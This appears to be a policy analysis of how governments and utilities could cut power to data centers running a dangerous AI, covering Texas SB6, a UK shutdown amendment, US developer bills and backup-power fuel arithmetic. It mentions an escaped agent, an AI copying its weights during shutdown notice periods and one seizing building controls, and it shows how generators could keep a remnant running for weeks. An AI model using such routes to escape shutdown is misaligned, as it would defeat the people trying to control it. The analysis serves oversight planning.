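Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 20 June 2025, requires large new electricity customers to accept disconnection when the grid runs short. Their utilities must prepare the physical switches beforehand. Legislators wrote the law to deal with power shortages rather than misaligned AI. ERCOT, the grid operator for about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand, decides when a shortage is bad enough to disconnect them.

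Legislators were concerned about growing demand for electricity. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), ERCOT expected demand to rise by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030, compared with a peak of 86 gigawatts in 2024. Utilities had blacked out millions of Texans during the winter storm of February 2021, so people had good reason to ask which customers would lose power in the next shortage.

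### Which sites the law covers

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* contains several powers over large customers, and each has its own scope and trigger.

| Power | Sites it covers | What has to happen first | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection in a firm load shed | Customers connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial and natural gas facilities | ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers | Come off the grid |
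| Backup generation order | New or expanded large loads whose backup generation can serve at least half their demand | ERCOT gives reasonable notice and uses up nearly all its market services | Run the generators or reduce demand |
| Paid reduction | Sites of 75 megawatts or more that volunteer | ERCOT expects an emergency and gives at least 24 hours' notice | Stay down until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely recall the site |
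| Conditions on co-location | New large loads that share a meter with an existing power plant | The state commission attaches conditions when it approves the arrangement | Whatever the conditions require, such as reducing demand during certain events |

A firm load shed, a grid operator's last resort, is the deliberate disconnection of customers who have paid for uninterrupted service. Before a new transmission-voltage customer connects, its utility must have a protocol for curtailing that customer in a load shed, "including the installation of any necessary equipment or technology". The Act does not name the equipment, but it would presumably include a breaker that the utility can open from its control room and a reliable communication line to the site's operators.

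This rule depends on the voltage of the connection and has no minimum size. Most of the Act's other rules apply only to new or expanded connections above a threshold, which the Public Utility Commission of Texas must set at 75 megawatts unless it finds that a lower figure is necessary. These limits exclude a good deal of computing. The equipment rule doesn't cover a campus that connected before 2026, or an ordinary leased data center that takes its power from a city's distribution network, which is where Colgan and colleagues placed their escaped agent.

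The Act also covers backup generators, the main reason that computers might keep running after a utility cuts their power. A large customer must tell its utility about its on-site backup generators, and the utility must pass the information to ERCOT. This information would be useful to anyone planning a shutdown, but it is incomplete because the Act counts only generators that cannot export power to the grid and that together can serve at least half of the site's demand. A site with generators for 40 percent of its demand could keep many servers running without being listed, as could a site with its own gas plant if the plant can sell power to the grid.

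Customers must also disclose whether they have made a similar request for service elsewhere in Texas and show that they own or lease the land. They do not have to say what the computers will do or who will use them.

### From ERCOT to the breaker

A hypothetical 200-megawatt data center connected in 2026 and has enough diesel generators to meet its whole demand. On a freezing evening, power plants begin to fail and ERCOT's reserves shrink. ERCOT first uses what it can buy, including reserve generation and cuts in demand that other customers have agreed to sell.

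ERCOT must decide in advance how bad conditions have to be before it warns sites with large backup generators. After giving that warning and using up its market services, except those that keep the grid's frequency steady, it may direct the utility to make the data center either start its generators or reduce its power use. The customer chooses which. An operator with full fuel tanks would almost certainly start the generators, which would give ERCOT its 200 megawatts back while the computers kept running.

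The law firm Butler Snow, in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, reads this power as covering sites on either side of the utility meter, so a data center cannot avoid it by taking electricity directly from a neighboring power plant. Unlike the federal emergency orders of January 2026, the Act does not let anyone exceed emissions limits, so a site that had used up the generator hours its air permit allows would have to reduce its electricity use.

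If the shortage gets worse, ERCOT orders a firm load shed and tells each utility how many megawatts to drop. The utility must confer with the data center "to the extent feasible" to coordinate the load shed. If nobody at the site answers, the equipment installed when the site was connected should let the utility open the breaker itself. When reserves recover, ERCOT lifts the order and the site reconnects.

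ERCOT and the utility can act quickly because their control rooms operate around the clock, and neither has to persuade a judge or find the owner of a particular rack. Texas is better prepared in this respect than the rest of the country, where an official would have to work out the procedure during the crisis. But each step in the Texas procedure depends on a power shortage. An older Texas rule lets a transmission company interrupt service on its own initiative, but that rule is for limiting damage from a grid disturbance, and the company must apply it without discriminating between customers.

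### A data center beside a wind farm

The commission's order of 23 July 2026 on an AI data center in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle, is among the first major tests of the Act. The site is a co-located load, meaning a data center built beside a power plant that supplies it. In September 2025, ERCOT told its board that it would recommend curtailing such sites before other firm customers (ERCOT, 2025).

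The power plant is Goodnight Wind, an existing 265.5-megawatt wind farm. The law firm White & Case, which dates the order to 24 July, reports in *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* that Crusoe, a data center developer, planned two sites behind the wind farm's single connection to the grid. The sites would share one meter, which would record their consumption minus the wind farm's production.

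The commission had approved Load One, the earlier of the two sites, 5–0 in April (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*). It required Load One to be able to shed 265.5 megawatts within 30 minutes. The July case was about Load Two, a 260-megawatt AI data center that Crusoe was developing in partnership with Google. In March, Crusoe had transferred the project to Ensign, a company set up to hold it.

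ERCOT wanted Load Two to shed all of its demand as well, which would bring the total to 525.5 megawatts, twice the wind farm's capacity. Crusoe, Ensign and the wind farm objected that this was double counting. They argued that the Act let the commission make up only for the generation that the grid lost when the wind farm began serving a private customer, and that Load One's obligation already did so.

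The commission answered that both data centers draw on the wind farm before any of its power reaches the grid. With every turbine at full output, the grid receives 265.5 megawatts if both sites shut down, as it did before either of them existed. If only Load One shuts down, Load Two uses 260 megawatts and the grid receives 5.5. The commission required both to shut down in an emergency because it wanted the wind farm's whole capacity available.

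The companies still had a fair point. With both data centers running on that windy day, the site imports about 260 megawatts, so switching off Load One alone would relieve the grid by 265 megawatts. A similar data center without a wind farm next door could keep drawing its full demand until ERCOT reached the backup or load-shed stage. But ERCOT argued that if the obligation were capped at the generator's size, developers could put a huge data center beside a token power plant and leave most of the demand outside ERCOT's control. The commission's order prevents this, which makes it a useful precedent for controlling an entire site.

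Crusoe also argued that shutting down within 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. An official trying to cut power to a dangerous AI would hear the same objection, probably from the same kind of company. Texas regulators have now rejected that objection when the only danger was a power shortage.

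Load Two must disconnect fully from the ERCOT system within 30 minutes of an instruction, which according to Construction Dive means opening a physical breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", and Load Two's operator may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. The operator receives no payment for the reduction, and the commission barred it from the paid demand-reduction programs run by ERCOT and the utilities. Ensign unsuccessfully objected that this deprived the grid of a load it could control.

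The conditions bind future owners, and the companies must return for a review three to five years after the order. A trade group for power companies and the gas producer BKV warned that such terms would discourage similar projects, but the commission did not address their arguments. Under the Act, only the commission, ERCOT, the local utility and the parties to the arrangement may take part in these cases, and the commission's staff had said that the two objectors lacked standing.

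Interconnection.fyi's newsletter on grid connections, *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More*, was more optimistic before the order. Crusoe and Ensign had applied for another data center at the same site under the same requirements, which suggested that developers could tolerate them. The application also disclosed plans for another 260-megawatt wind facility there by May 2027.

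Developers may respond to the conditions by relying less on the grid. Chris Talley, co-founder of the data service GridTracker, told reporters that a data center built this way now essentially needs full backup capacity, enough to carry its load off the grid for a meaningful period. He called this an untested assumption. White & Case also expects that the 30-minute rule could encourage long-duration batteries and sites that run entirely on their own power. Crusoe's wider site already has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction, although the plan is for Load Two to share the wind farm's connection.

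"Full curtailment" in the order means only that the site takes no electricity from the grid, so it may not stop an AI system running there. The more often ERCOT uses its authority to disconnect data centers, the more reason developers have to buy equipment that keeps their computers running without the grid.

Talley pointed to a pending application from Amazon and the power company Vistra for a data center campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, southwest of Fort Worth. The commission's decision should show whether it will apply the same terms to a plant whose output doesn't depend on the wind.

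### Sites that drop off the grid by themselves

On 9 July 2026, two weeks before the wind-farm order, the commission voted 5–0 for rules on staying connected during a brief disturbance, known as ride-through (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*; Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). The rules cover data centers and cryptocurrency miners that received ERCOT's approval to switch on from 15 November 2025.

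Data centers protect their equipment by switching to backup power within milliseconds of a grid disturbance. Ricardo de Azevedo of ON.energy told Webb that if 2.6 gigawatts tripped at once in West Texas, the whole region could lose power. His company sells backup power designed to ride through such disturbances, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but ERCOT also warned of instability.

Under the rules, ERCOT could order a data center to disconnect from its grid if the data center trips off during a disturbance. The data center would presumably have to stay off until its owner could show that the problem was fixed. Unlike load shedding, the order would apply to one site because of that site's own behavior, and it could outlast the disturbance by weeks.

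However, the behavior in question is electrical. Whether a data center complies or risks losing its grid connection depends on the design of its power equipment, regardless of whether the model it runs is dangerous.

Jessi Goostree of the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, estimated that compliance would cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. At that rate, the cost for a 260-megawatt site would be $130 million to $260 million. She thought ERCOT should have studied whether new transmission lines and power plants could solve the problem instead.

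Data centers and other large industrial users made a more basic objection, that ERCOT has no authority to regulate retail customers of any size. According to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, they also argued that the commission should not have approved ERCOT's proposal, and litigation could follow. Katie Coleman represents a group of industrial users that the rules do not affect. She called the rules a "dangerous precedent" and said ERCOT lacked the expertise to set requirements for gas export terminals or chip factories.

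R. Floyd Walker of the commission's staff replied that regulating a data center's infrastructure is different from regulating the data center. He wrote that rules for home wiring affect homeowners, but that nobody would describe them as regulating homeowners.

Walker's analogy is a good defense of the ride-through rules. A data center's power equipment can endanger others regardless of what its computers are doing, just as a house's wiring can endanger the neighbors regardless of what the family does inside. But the analogy works only because the rules don't restrict the customer's activities. If the commission ordered a site off the grid because of the software on its servers, it could hardly defend the order as a regulation of electrical equipment.

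The commission and ERCOT seem to recognize that their authority could be firmer. According to the Post-Register's *Abbott announces actions protecting residents from Data Center costs*, they have asked legislators to clarify their power to set more reliability requirements for data centers, and to require data centers to register with them.

They also want to extend the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act to large data centers. This 2021 state law is meant to keep companies with ties to certain hostile governments away from critical infrastructure. Extending it would be a step toward treating a data center as a security risk, though the risk is that a foreign actor would use it to threaten the grid.

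### The pause on new connections

On 3 August 2026, Governor Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process before any more could move forward, according to *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026). ERCOT postponed the next phase of its study of connection requests, which was due to start four days later.

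The pause affected only sites waiting to connect. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) puts the queue at 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's peak demand in 2024. Data centers that already had power kept it, so the pause would not have stopped an AI system running in Texas at the time.

The audit shows how much influence a state has before a site connects to the grid. A developer waiting for power has little choice but to answer the state's questions. The audit asks about funding, the source of the electricity, water use, ownership and relations with the local community. White & Case notes that it collects information and imposes no new policy. Officials could also have asked what the site would run and how its operator would shut it down, including the generators. Those answers would have been much easier to get in August than after the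 site had opened.

This influence is limited because Texas wants the industry's investment. In September the commission adopted less strict standards for connecting large loads than it had proposed in March, dropping a non-refundable fee and extending deadlines. The Act itself requires the commission to design the standards to support business development.

### Using these powers against an AI system

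Senate Bill 6 allows ERCOT to disconnect data centers only during grid emergencies. When the grid has plenty of power, the law would give ERCOT no basis for disconnecting a data center, however dangerous its software.

ERCOT could not easily fake a grid emergency. It publishes the state of the grid, power companies trade on that information, and the Act requires ERCOT to count a backup generation order as a firm load shed when it adjusts prices. A false emergency would therefore affect the wholesale market, and traders would notice quickly. The utility would also have good reason to doubt an order to shed load when the grid had power to spare.

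The equipment could still be useful under another authority. If the President declared a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary could use the breakers, procedures and contacts that Texas utilities have ready for their newest large customers, along with ERCOT's information about many of those customers' generators. ERCOT also knows how to disconnect large loads in stages, which officials would need to do if they wanted to cut power to several AI campuses at once.

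The notice periods of 30 or 60 minutes are meant to let a data center's operator save its work and shut down its servers in good order, but a system trying to escape could use that time to copy itself. A trillion-weight model is two terabytes, which would take roughly 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit network link, and a large data center has many faster links. To prevent this, people would have to cut the network before giving notice or cut the power without notice.

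Texas could amend the Act to cover dangerous AI. The Act would need a new trigger, and someone other than ERCOT would have to decide when it was met, because Coleman's doubt about ERCOT's expertise in chip factories applies even more to judging whether people have lost control of a language model. Legislators would also have to remove data centers' option to run their generators instead of curtailing. That option makes sense in a shortage, when a data center running on diesel helps everyone else, but it would let a dangerous AI keep running.

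## The UK amendment to let ministers shut down data centres

British legislators have proposed a power to shut down data centers because of the AI running in them, which the Texas law does not include. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed it in May 2026 as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends Britain's cybersecurity rules to more kinds of company, including data center operators. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, made a similar proposal in the House of Lords in September. That month the government rejected the idea, and in October it proposed a different power.

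According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel worked on the amendment with a campaign group that wants stricter regulation of AI. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel names two types of national emergency that call for long-term planning, one involving climate and nature and the other involving AI and data centers.

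### The trigger

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow ministers to make regulations creating a power to shut down data centres. Even if Parliament passed the clause, nobody could order a shutdown until a government chose to write those regulations.

The Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible, would then need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised the security or operation of a computer network covered by the Bill. An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" must have caused or contributed to the compromise. The compromise must also be reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

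This test avoids the question of how much human control over an AI system is adequate, which Somani and colleagues at RAND found hard to answer. The minister would not have to show that people had lost control of the system or that it was misaligned. The test would also cover criminals using an AI system that follows their instructions to bring down hospitals, because the clause includes harm "through autonomous or non-autonomous means".

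However, the clause defines "used or deployed" as made available to "a substantial number of individuals within the United Kingdom" or to providers of essential services. A popular chatbot would meet that definition. The escaped agent that Colgan and colleagues imagine probably would not, because a single firm runs it for its own operations. A model still in training would also fall outside the clause, both because the public cannot use it and because it may not have compromised anything yet. Sobel may have included the definition to exclude small systems, but the requirement of catastrophic risk already excludes them. Deleting the definition would solve much of the problem.

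### From the minister to the operator

The Secretary of State would decide alone, without a judge's approval. Within seven days the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. A ministerial decision could be much faster than going to court, but the minister would know no more than a utility about what the computers were doing, and the clause names no one to advise on that.

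According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), another amendment would have required the national incident response team to share technical information about incidents involving machine learning with the AI Security Institute, a government body, within 72 hours. The benefit would have been small because an agent could do a lot in that time, but the institute's advice might still have helped a minister decide whether to keep a site off.

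Sobel's clause is more specific about preparation. The regulations would have to make operators of AI data centers install shutdown equipment, give the minister secure communication channels, and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would be an offence. The minister would also have to publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their existing powers to help. A local council might then ask about shutdown equipment before approving a new data center.

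The exercises could be especially valuable because an operator that had never tried to shut down a whole site might discover only in an emergency that its generators restart automatically, or that the staff with the right keys work only during the day.

If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had broken these rules or was about to, the regulations could allow the minister to close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the measures and order compensation.

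Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would receive as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown. But the amendment itself requires written notice of "the action taken", which would come afterward. Notifying operators afterward is better for stopping an AI system that might copy itself elsewhere.

Another weakness in the drafting is that the clause makes it an offence to fail to meet the preparation requirements, but does not separately make it an offence to disobey a shutdown direction. Ministers could presumably add a duty to obey in the regulations. The clause's notice and High Court procedure also applies only to the enforcement measures, so an operator that wanted to contest the original direction would probably have to use judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging a minister's decision in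 court.

### A shutdown order that does not mention electricity

The clause leaves the method of shutdown to the regulations or the operator, who might stop the AI software, switch off the servers or cut power to the building. It does not define "shutdown" or mention electricity, generators or the grid.

This is an advantage at a site with its own generators. In Texas, a data center ordered off the grid can comply and keep its computers running on backup power. A British operator ordered to shut down a data center would have to stop the computers to comply, whatever was powering them. The order would also go to the company that normally controls the generators. In a leased data center, however, the landlord might still need help from tenants who own batteries.

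The minister could order the shutdown of a particular AI system instead of the whole site. Sobel told the Commons that most British data centers are in Greater London, and the government considers them essential to almost all economic activity. Stopping one system could therefore avoid disrupting many other businesses, if the operator could identify the machines running it and trusted the software controlling them.

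The clause would be less useful if the operator could not carry out the order, for example because the AI system had taken over the building's controls. The minister might then want the local electricity network company to open its breakers, but the clause gives no express power over that company. The enforcement provisions allow "any other action necessary" to control the risk, and a court might read those words to include cutting the grid supply. But those provisions apply only when the minister believes that someone has committed an offence or is about to, and an operator locked out of its own systems may have committed no offence.

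The regulations could deal with much of this by requiring a manual switch downstream of both the generators and the batteries, with no connection to the building's computer network.

After a shutdown, the clause would require the data center's operator to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another before resuming operations. It leaves the choice of measures to the regulations, which should at least require the operator to secure the system's weights and close any accounts that could be used to restart it.

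### What British ministers can already do

Britain's existing electricity laws, like the American ones, were mostly written for emergencies in the supply of energy. The Energy Act 1976 lets the government regulate or prohibit the supply and use of electricity and fuel after it declares an emergency affecting either. Because the Act covers fuel, ministers could use it in a severe shortage to restrict a data center's diesel generators as well as its grid supply, but they could not easily use it when fuel and electricity were plentiful.

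Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 allows the Secretary of State to direct electricity companies to protect their installations or reduce the effects of a civil emergency. The emergency must be likely to disrupt electricity supplies, so an AI agent attacking the grid could fall under the section, but one attacking only hospital records would not. The government also has an Electricity Supply Emergency Code for long shortages, under which network companies would disconnect districts in rotation. The code is designed for sharing scarce power, so it would not help much with shutting down one building.

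The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life or disruption to health services, energy, money or communications. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. The government could use them to order a data center to switch off its computers and generators. A senior minister can issue them without the King's approval if getting it would cause serious delay.

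The Act allows emergency regulations only if the need is urgent, existing law is inadequate or too slow to rely on, and the measures are proportionate. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers did not use Part 2 during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they might hesitate to use it against an AI system whose danger was in dispute.

According to Computer Weekly, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti wrote on X that Britain is not truly sovereign on AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on threats within its territory. This seems to overstate the legal problem, because the 2004 Act probably provides the authority in a sufficiently serious case. His complaint is stronger when applied to preparation, since a minister using emergency regulations today would have to find the operator, explain an unfamiliar order and hope that the site had a practical way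 to carry it out. Sobel's clause would require operators to solve those problems beforehand.

### American bills aimed at developers

Bills in the US Congress would place the duty on AI developers rather than on data centers or electricity companies. Legislators introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in late July 2026, and members of both parties supported it. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the act would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree, spoke in favor of it.

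Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. Eight days earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill with the same name. ITPro discusses Kean's bill among proposals to require that developers of advanced models be able to cut off access to them. ITPro wrote that it could be months before President Trump signed any such bill into law.

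Under a duty on developers, the company can withdraw a model from every site it controls, including sites abroad, without disturbing anyone else's computers. It can also act sooner than a minister who first has to find the right building. But the duty does not help if the developer no longer controls the model, as in the case Colgan and colleagues describe, or if someone has stolen the weights. A shutdown order to a data center could work in those cases because it does not depend on who built the model.

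Companies that use AI agents may not have a working switch either. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 percent lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 percent Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding is a reason to require shutdown tests under either kind of law.

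### The objection that the models run abroad

MPs debated Sobel's clause on 16 June. The Bill went to the Lords the next day, evidently without the clause, since Clement-Jones had to propose the power again. The Lords held committee sittings on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). These were in Grand Committee, where a single objection can stop an amendment, so Clement-Jones needed the government's agreement to succeed at that stage.

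TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Clement-Jones wanted a "democratically accountable" power for use only as a last resort. He spoke of halting a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". Sobel's clause applies only after a compromise has happened, so a clause matching Clement-Jones's description would let ministers act earlier.

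The government answered that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if the same systems remained available or developers built them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is strong when the purpose is to stop people from using a model. If a minister shut down the London servers behind a popular chatbot, its developer could serve British users from another country.

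Foreign ownership is a different problem from foreign location, because a British minister could still order an American company to shut down a building in London. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited estimates that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70 to 80 percent of the public cloud market. Mark Boost, who runs Civo, a British cloud provider that wants to replace foreign suppliers, argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain should also reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

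In his post on X, Miotti said the power was worth having anyway because attackers might use British data centers, or a company might develop superintelligent AI in Britain. During an attack, a shutdown would stop the British machines involved, although an attacker with computers elsewhere could continue. The victims might also be abroad, and their governments would need Britain to act. If every government declined because the same system could run somewhere else, none would be ready to stop the copies on its own territory.

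Miotti's second reason is better in principle, because a training run concentrated at one site is the easiest kind of AI project to stop by shutting down a building. But Sobel's text does not properly cover such runs. A model in training would probably fall outside the trigger, and "superintelligent AI" appears only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to consider in reports every six months. The minister might be able to close a training site whose operator refused to install the shutdown equipment, but an operator that installed it could keep training.

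The government has sought powers that better fit its own objection. Baroness Lloyd's amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers order certain providers of important services to stop using or disable another company's product, wherever in the world the supplier is, if its use created a national security risk. A minister could order a water company to disconnect from a dangerous foreign model, but the model would keep running.

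Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government tabled another clause in October. It would let ministers regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. That might help officials discover a dangerous system before it reached Britain. But if a foreign developer refused to cooperate, ministers would still need another government's help to switch off the developer's data centers.

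## How sixty data centers in Northern Virginia left the grid and kept running

A data center disconnected from the grid runs on its own batteries and generators, whoever orders the disconnection. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a fault on a single power line led dozens of data centers in Northern Virginia to disconnect at once. Their own equipment switched them to backup power, the computers kept running, and most of the lost demand did not return to the grid for hours. No AI system had misbehaved, so nobody had a reason to try to stop the generators. But this event and the larger ones that followed are good evidence of how cutting grid power affects the computers and everyone else's electricity.

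Carrier Management (2025) reports that 60 data centers left the grid, while Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, put the number at about 70.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the incident began at about 7 p.m., when a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt transmission line. The arrester, which normally diverts the surge from a lightning strike into the ground, left a permanent short circuit. The line's breakers opened, as they should, and then automatically closed again to test the line. Utilities set breakers to do this because most faults on overhead lines disappear almost at once. This fault remained, so each time the breakers closed, the short circuit returned and pulled the local voltage down to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

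Each end of the line tried three times. The first attempts coincided, so the data centers saw six dips in all.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length in milliseconds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reclose together |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | One end recloses |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | The other end recloses |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | The first end tries for the last time |
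| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | The other end tries for the last time |

Many of the data centers had controls that counted voltage dips. After a set number of dips within a set time, typically three in one minute, the controls moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. In its slides, NERC (2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. By then the voltage had been low for a total of about a sixth of a second, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment.

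The loss totaled about 1,500 megawatts, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Each one protected its own building, but the sites reacted together because nobody had coordinated the settings with the way utilities reclose their lines, and companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus.

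The transfer worked inside the buildings. Savalia writes that in such an event the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". A utility that opened its breakers to stop an AI system would trigger the same transfer, and the system's only sign of the outage might be a message from the building's power monitors.

### How the backup takes over

The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) acts first. Colin McCormick of the advisory firm Carbon Direct says in an interview that a site takes about 20 milliseconds to drop off the grid (Roberts, 2026, *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*). Operators usually size the UPS batteries to last between a few minutes and a quarter of an hour.

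If the grid doesn't return within a few seconds, the controls start the backup generators. A standby diesel generator can usually reach full speed and take on load in 10 to 30 seconds, though a large site may need another minute or two to bring all of its generators online in sequence. Once transfer switches connect the generators, they power the site and recharge the batteries for as long as there is fuel. Many operators store enough fuel for one or two days at full load, or longer in some cases, and have contracts for further deliveries.

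The design of the UPS also affects how a site returns to the grid. NERC describes central units of 2 to 5 megawatts and small ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts mounted in the racks. Both kinds normally switch the servers back automatically once the voltage recovers, unless a counting scheme prevents it. A third design uses a heavy flywheel instead of batteries to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch a site with this design back to the grid by hand.

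Automatic reconnection would complicate a deliberate shutdown. If a utility briefly restored the supply, by mistake or to help a neighboring customer, a site with ordinary batteries could reconnect on its own. The utility would have to lock its breakers open and make sure no second line fed the same building.

### Backup at AI training sites

Companies that sell cloud computing generally buy enough generators to meet a site's whole demand, because their customers pay for uninterrupted service. A developer training a model needs generators less, because the run can resume from its last checkpoint. The developer could give full backup only to storage, network equipment and cooling, and let the GPUs stop when the grid fails. At a site built that way, a utility could halt a training run in minutes without anyone else's help.

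Officials could not assume, however, that a given AI campus lacked full backup. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that Microsoft requires 99.999 percent reliability from a planned 2.67-gigawatt AI campus in West Texas, which would allow about five minutes of downtime a year. Idle GPUs are expensive, and an owner who expects to serve customers from the same building later has a reason to install full backup from the start.

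The equipment at a training site may also perform worse than its rating suggests. Training makes all the GPUs in a cluster speed up and slow down together, and the resulting swings in demand wear out the equipment that supplies the power. Malik reports that some batteries installed to smooth these swings needed replacing within months or even weeks, and that cranks had broken off in small gas engines. One person who finances data centers said some sites were running closer to 80 percent of the time, although their investors had assumed they would run constantly. Worn batteries might not last the few minutes until the generators start. That would help someone trying to cut the power, but a shutdown plan should not depend on it.

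### Fuel for a 100-megawatt site

Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts, including cooling, and has batteries that can run it for five minutes and enough diesel generators to carry the full load. The batteries must hold 100 megawatts times one-twelfth of an hour, or about 8.3 megawatt-hours. A power cut of less than five minutes would not shut the data center down, even if every generator failed to start.

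A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.07 gallons for each kilowatt-hour it produces, so a 100-megawatt site uses 7,000 gallons an hour, or 168,000 gallons a day. If its tanks hold 336,000 gallons, the generators could run for two days after a grid cut. The batteries, which the generators would have kept charged, could then power the site for another five minutes. At the same rate, the 1,260 megawatts that stayed off the grid in July 2024 would have needed about 88,000 gallons an hour.

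Blocking fuel deliveries then becomes a second way to stop the computers. A road tanker carries about 8,000 gallons, so at full load the site would need 21 of them a day, or one about every 70 minutes. Trucks are easy to see, and police could turn them back at the gate without touching any electrical equipment. Officials could also ask suppliers to stop delivering. A fuel dealer might find it easier to cut off the site than a utility would, because a utility generally has a legal duty to serve its customers and a dealer has only a contract. The dealer could still face a claim for breach.

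Cutting grid power works well against a site that keeps all its computers running. But an operator who wanted to keep one system running could turn off most of the computers and make the backup fuel last much longer.

| Load kept running | Fuel used per day | How long 336,000 gallons lasts | Tankers needed after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 168,000 gallons | 2 days | 21 a day |
| 20 megawatts | 33,600 gallons | 10 days | About 4 a day |
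| 2.5 megawatts | 4,200 gallons | 80 days | About 1 every 2 days |

The last row shows one power pod in the standard design from Argonne National Laboratory, and a single pod could run many copies of a large model. Eighty days is the best case for the operator, because generators often have separate tanks, so staff would have to move fuel between them, and an engine running at light load burns more fuel per kilowatt-hour. But even twenty days would be far longer than officials could wait. Stopping fuel deliveries could end a big training run within days, but it would be a poor way to stop a model that was already trained and needed only a few racks.

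To stop a small remnant still running on generators, people would have to go in and shut off the engines. That is manageable at one site but would be a large job across a region. Data center permits in Virginia cover about 10,000 generators, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*.

### How a loss of demand can threaten supply

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at each moment. When a large block of demand disappears, the plants briefly supply more power than customers use. Their turbines speed up, which raises the frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America. Voltage rises too, because the lines near the disconnected customers carry much less current while equipment that was supporting the voltage under heavy load is still switched on.

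Power plants disconnect to prevent damage if frequency or voltage goes too far outside its normal range. If enough of them disconnected, the grid would go from too much power to too little, and operators might have to black out other customers. Savalia adds that a plant already running at its minimum output cannot go any lower. Grid operators keep reserves for sudden changes, but Doug Bryan, also of Carbon Direct, told Roberts that these are better suited to losing a power plant than to losing demand.

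The July 2024 disturbance was mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which had been supporting it. Carrier Management calls the event a "near-miss" and says PJM and the local utility, Dominion Energy, cut power plant output to avoid cascading outages. NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level. NERC's account is more reliable on how close the grid came to failing because it had the measurements, though NERC agreed that a larger loss could be worse.

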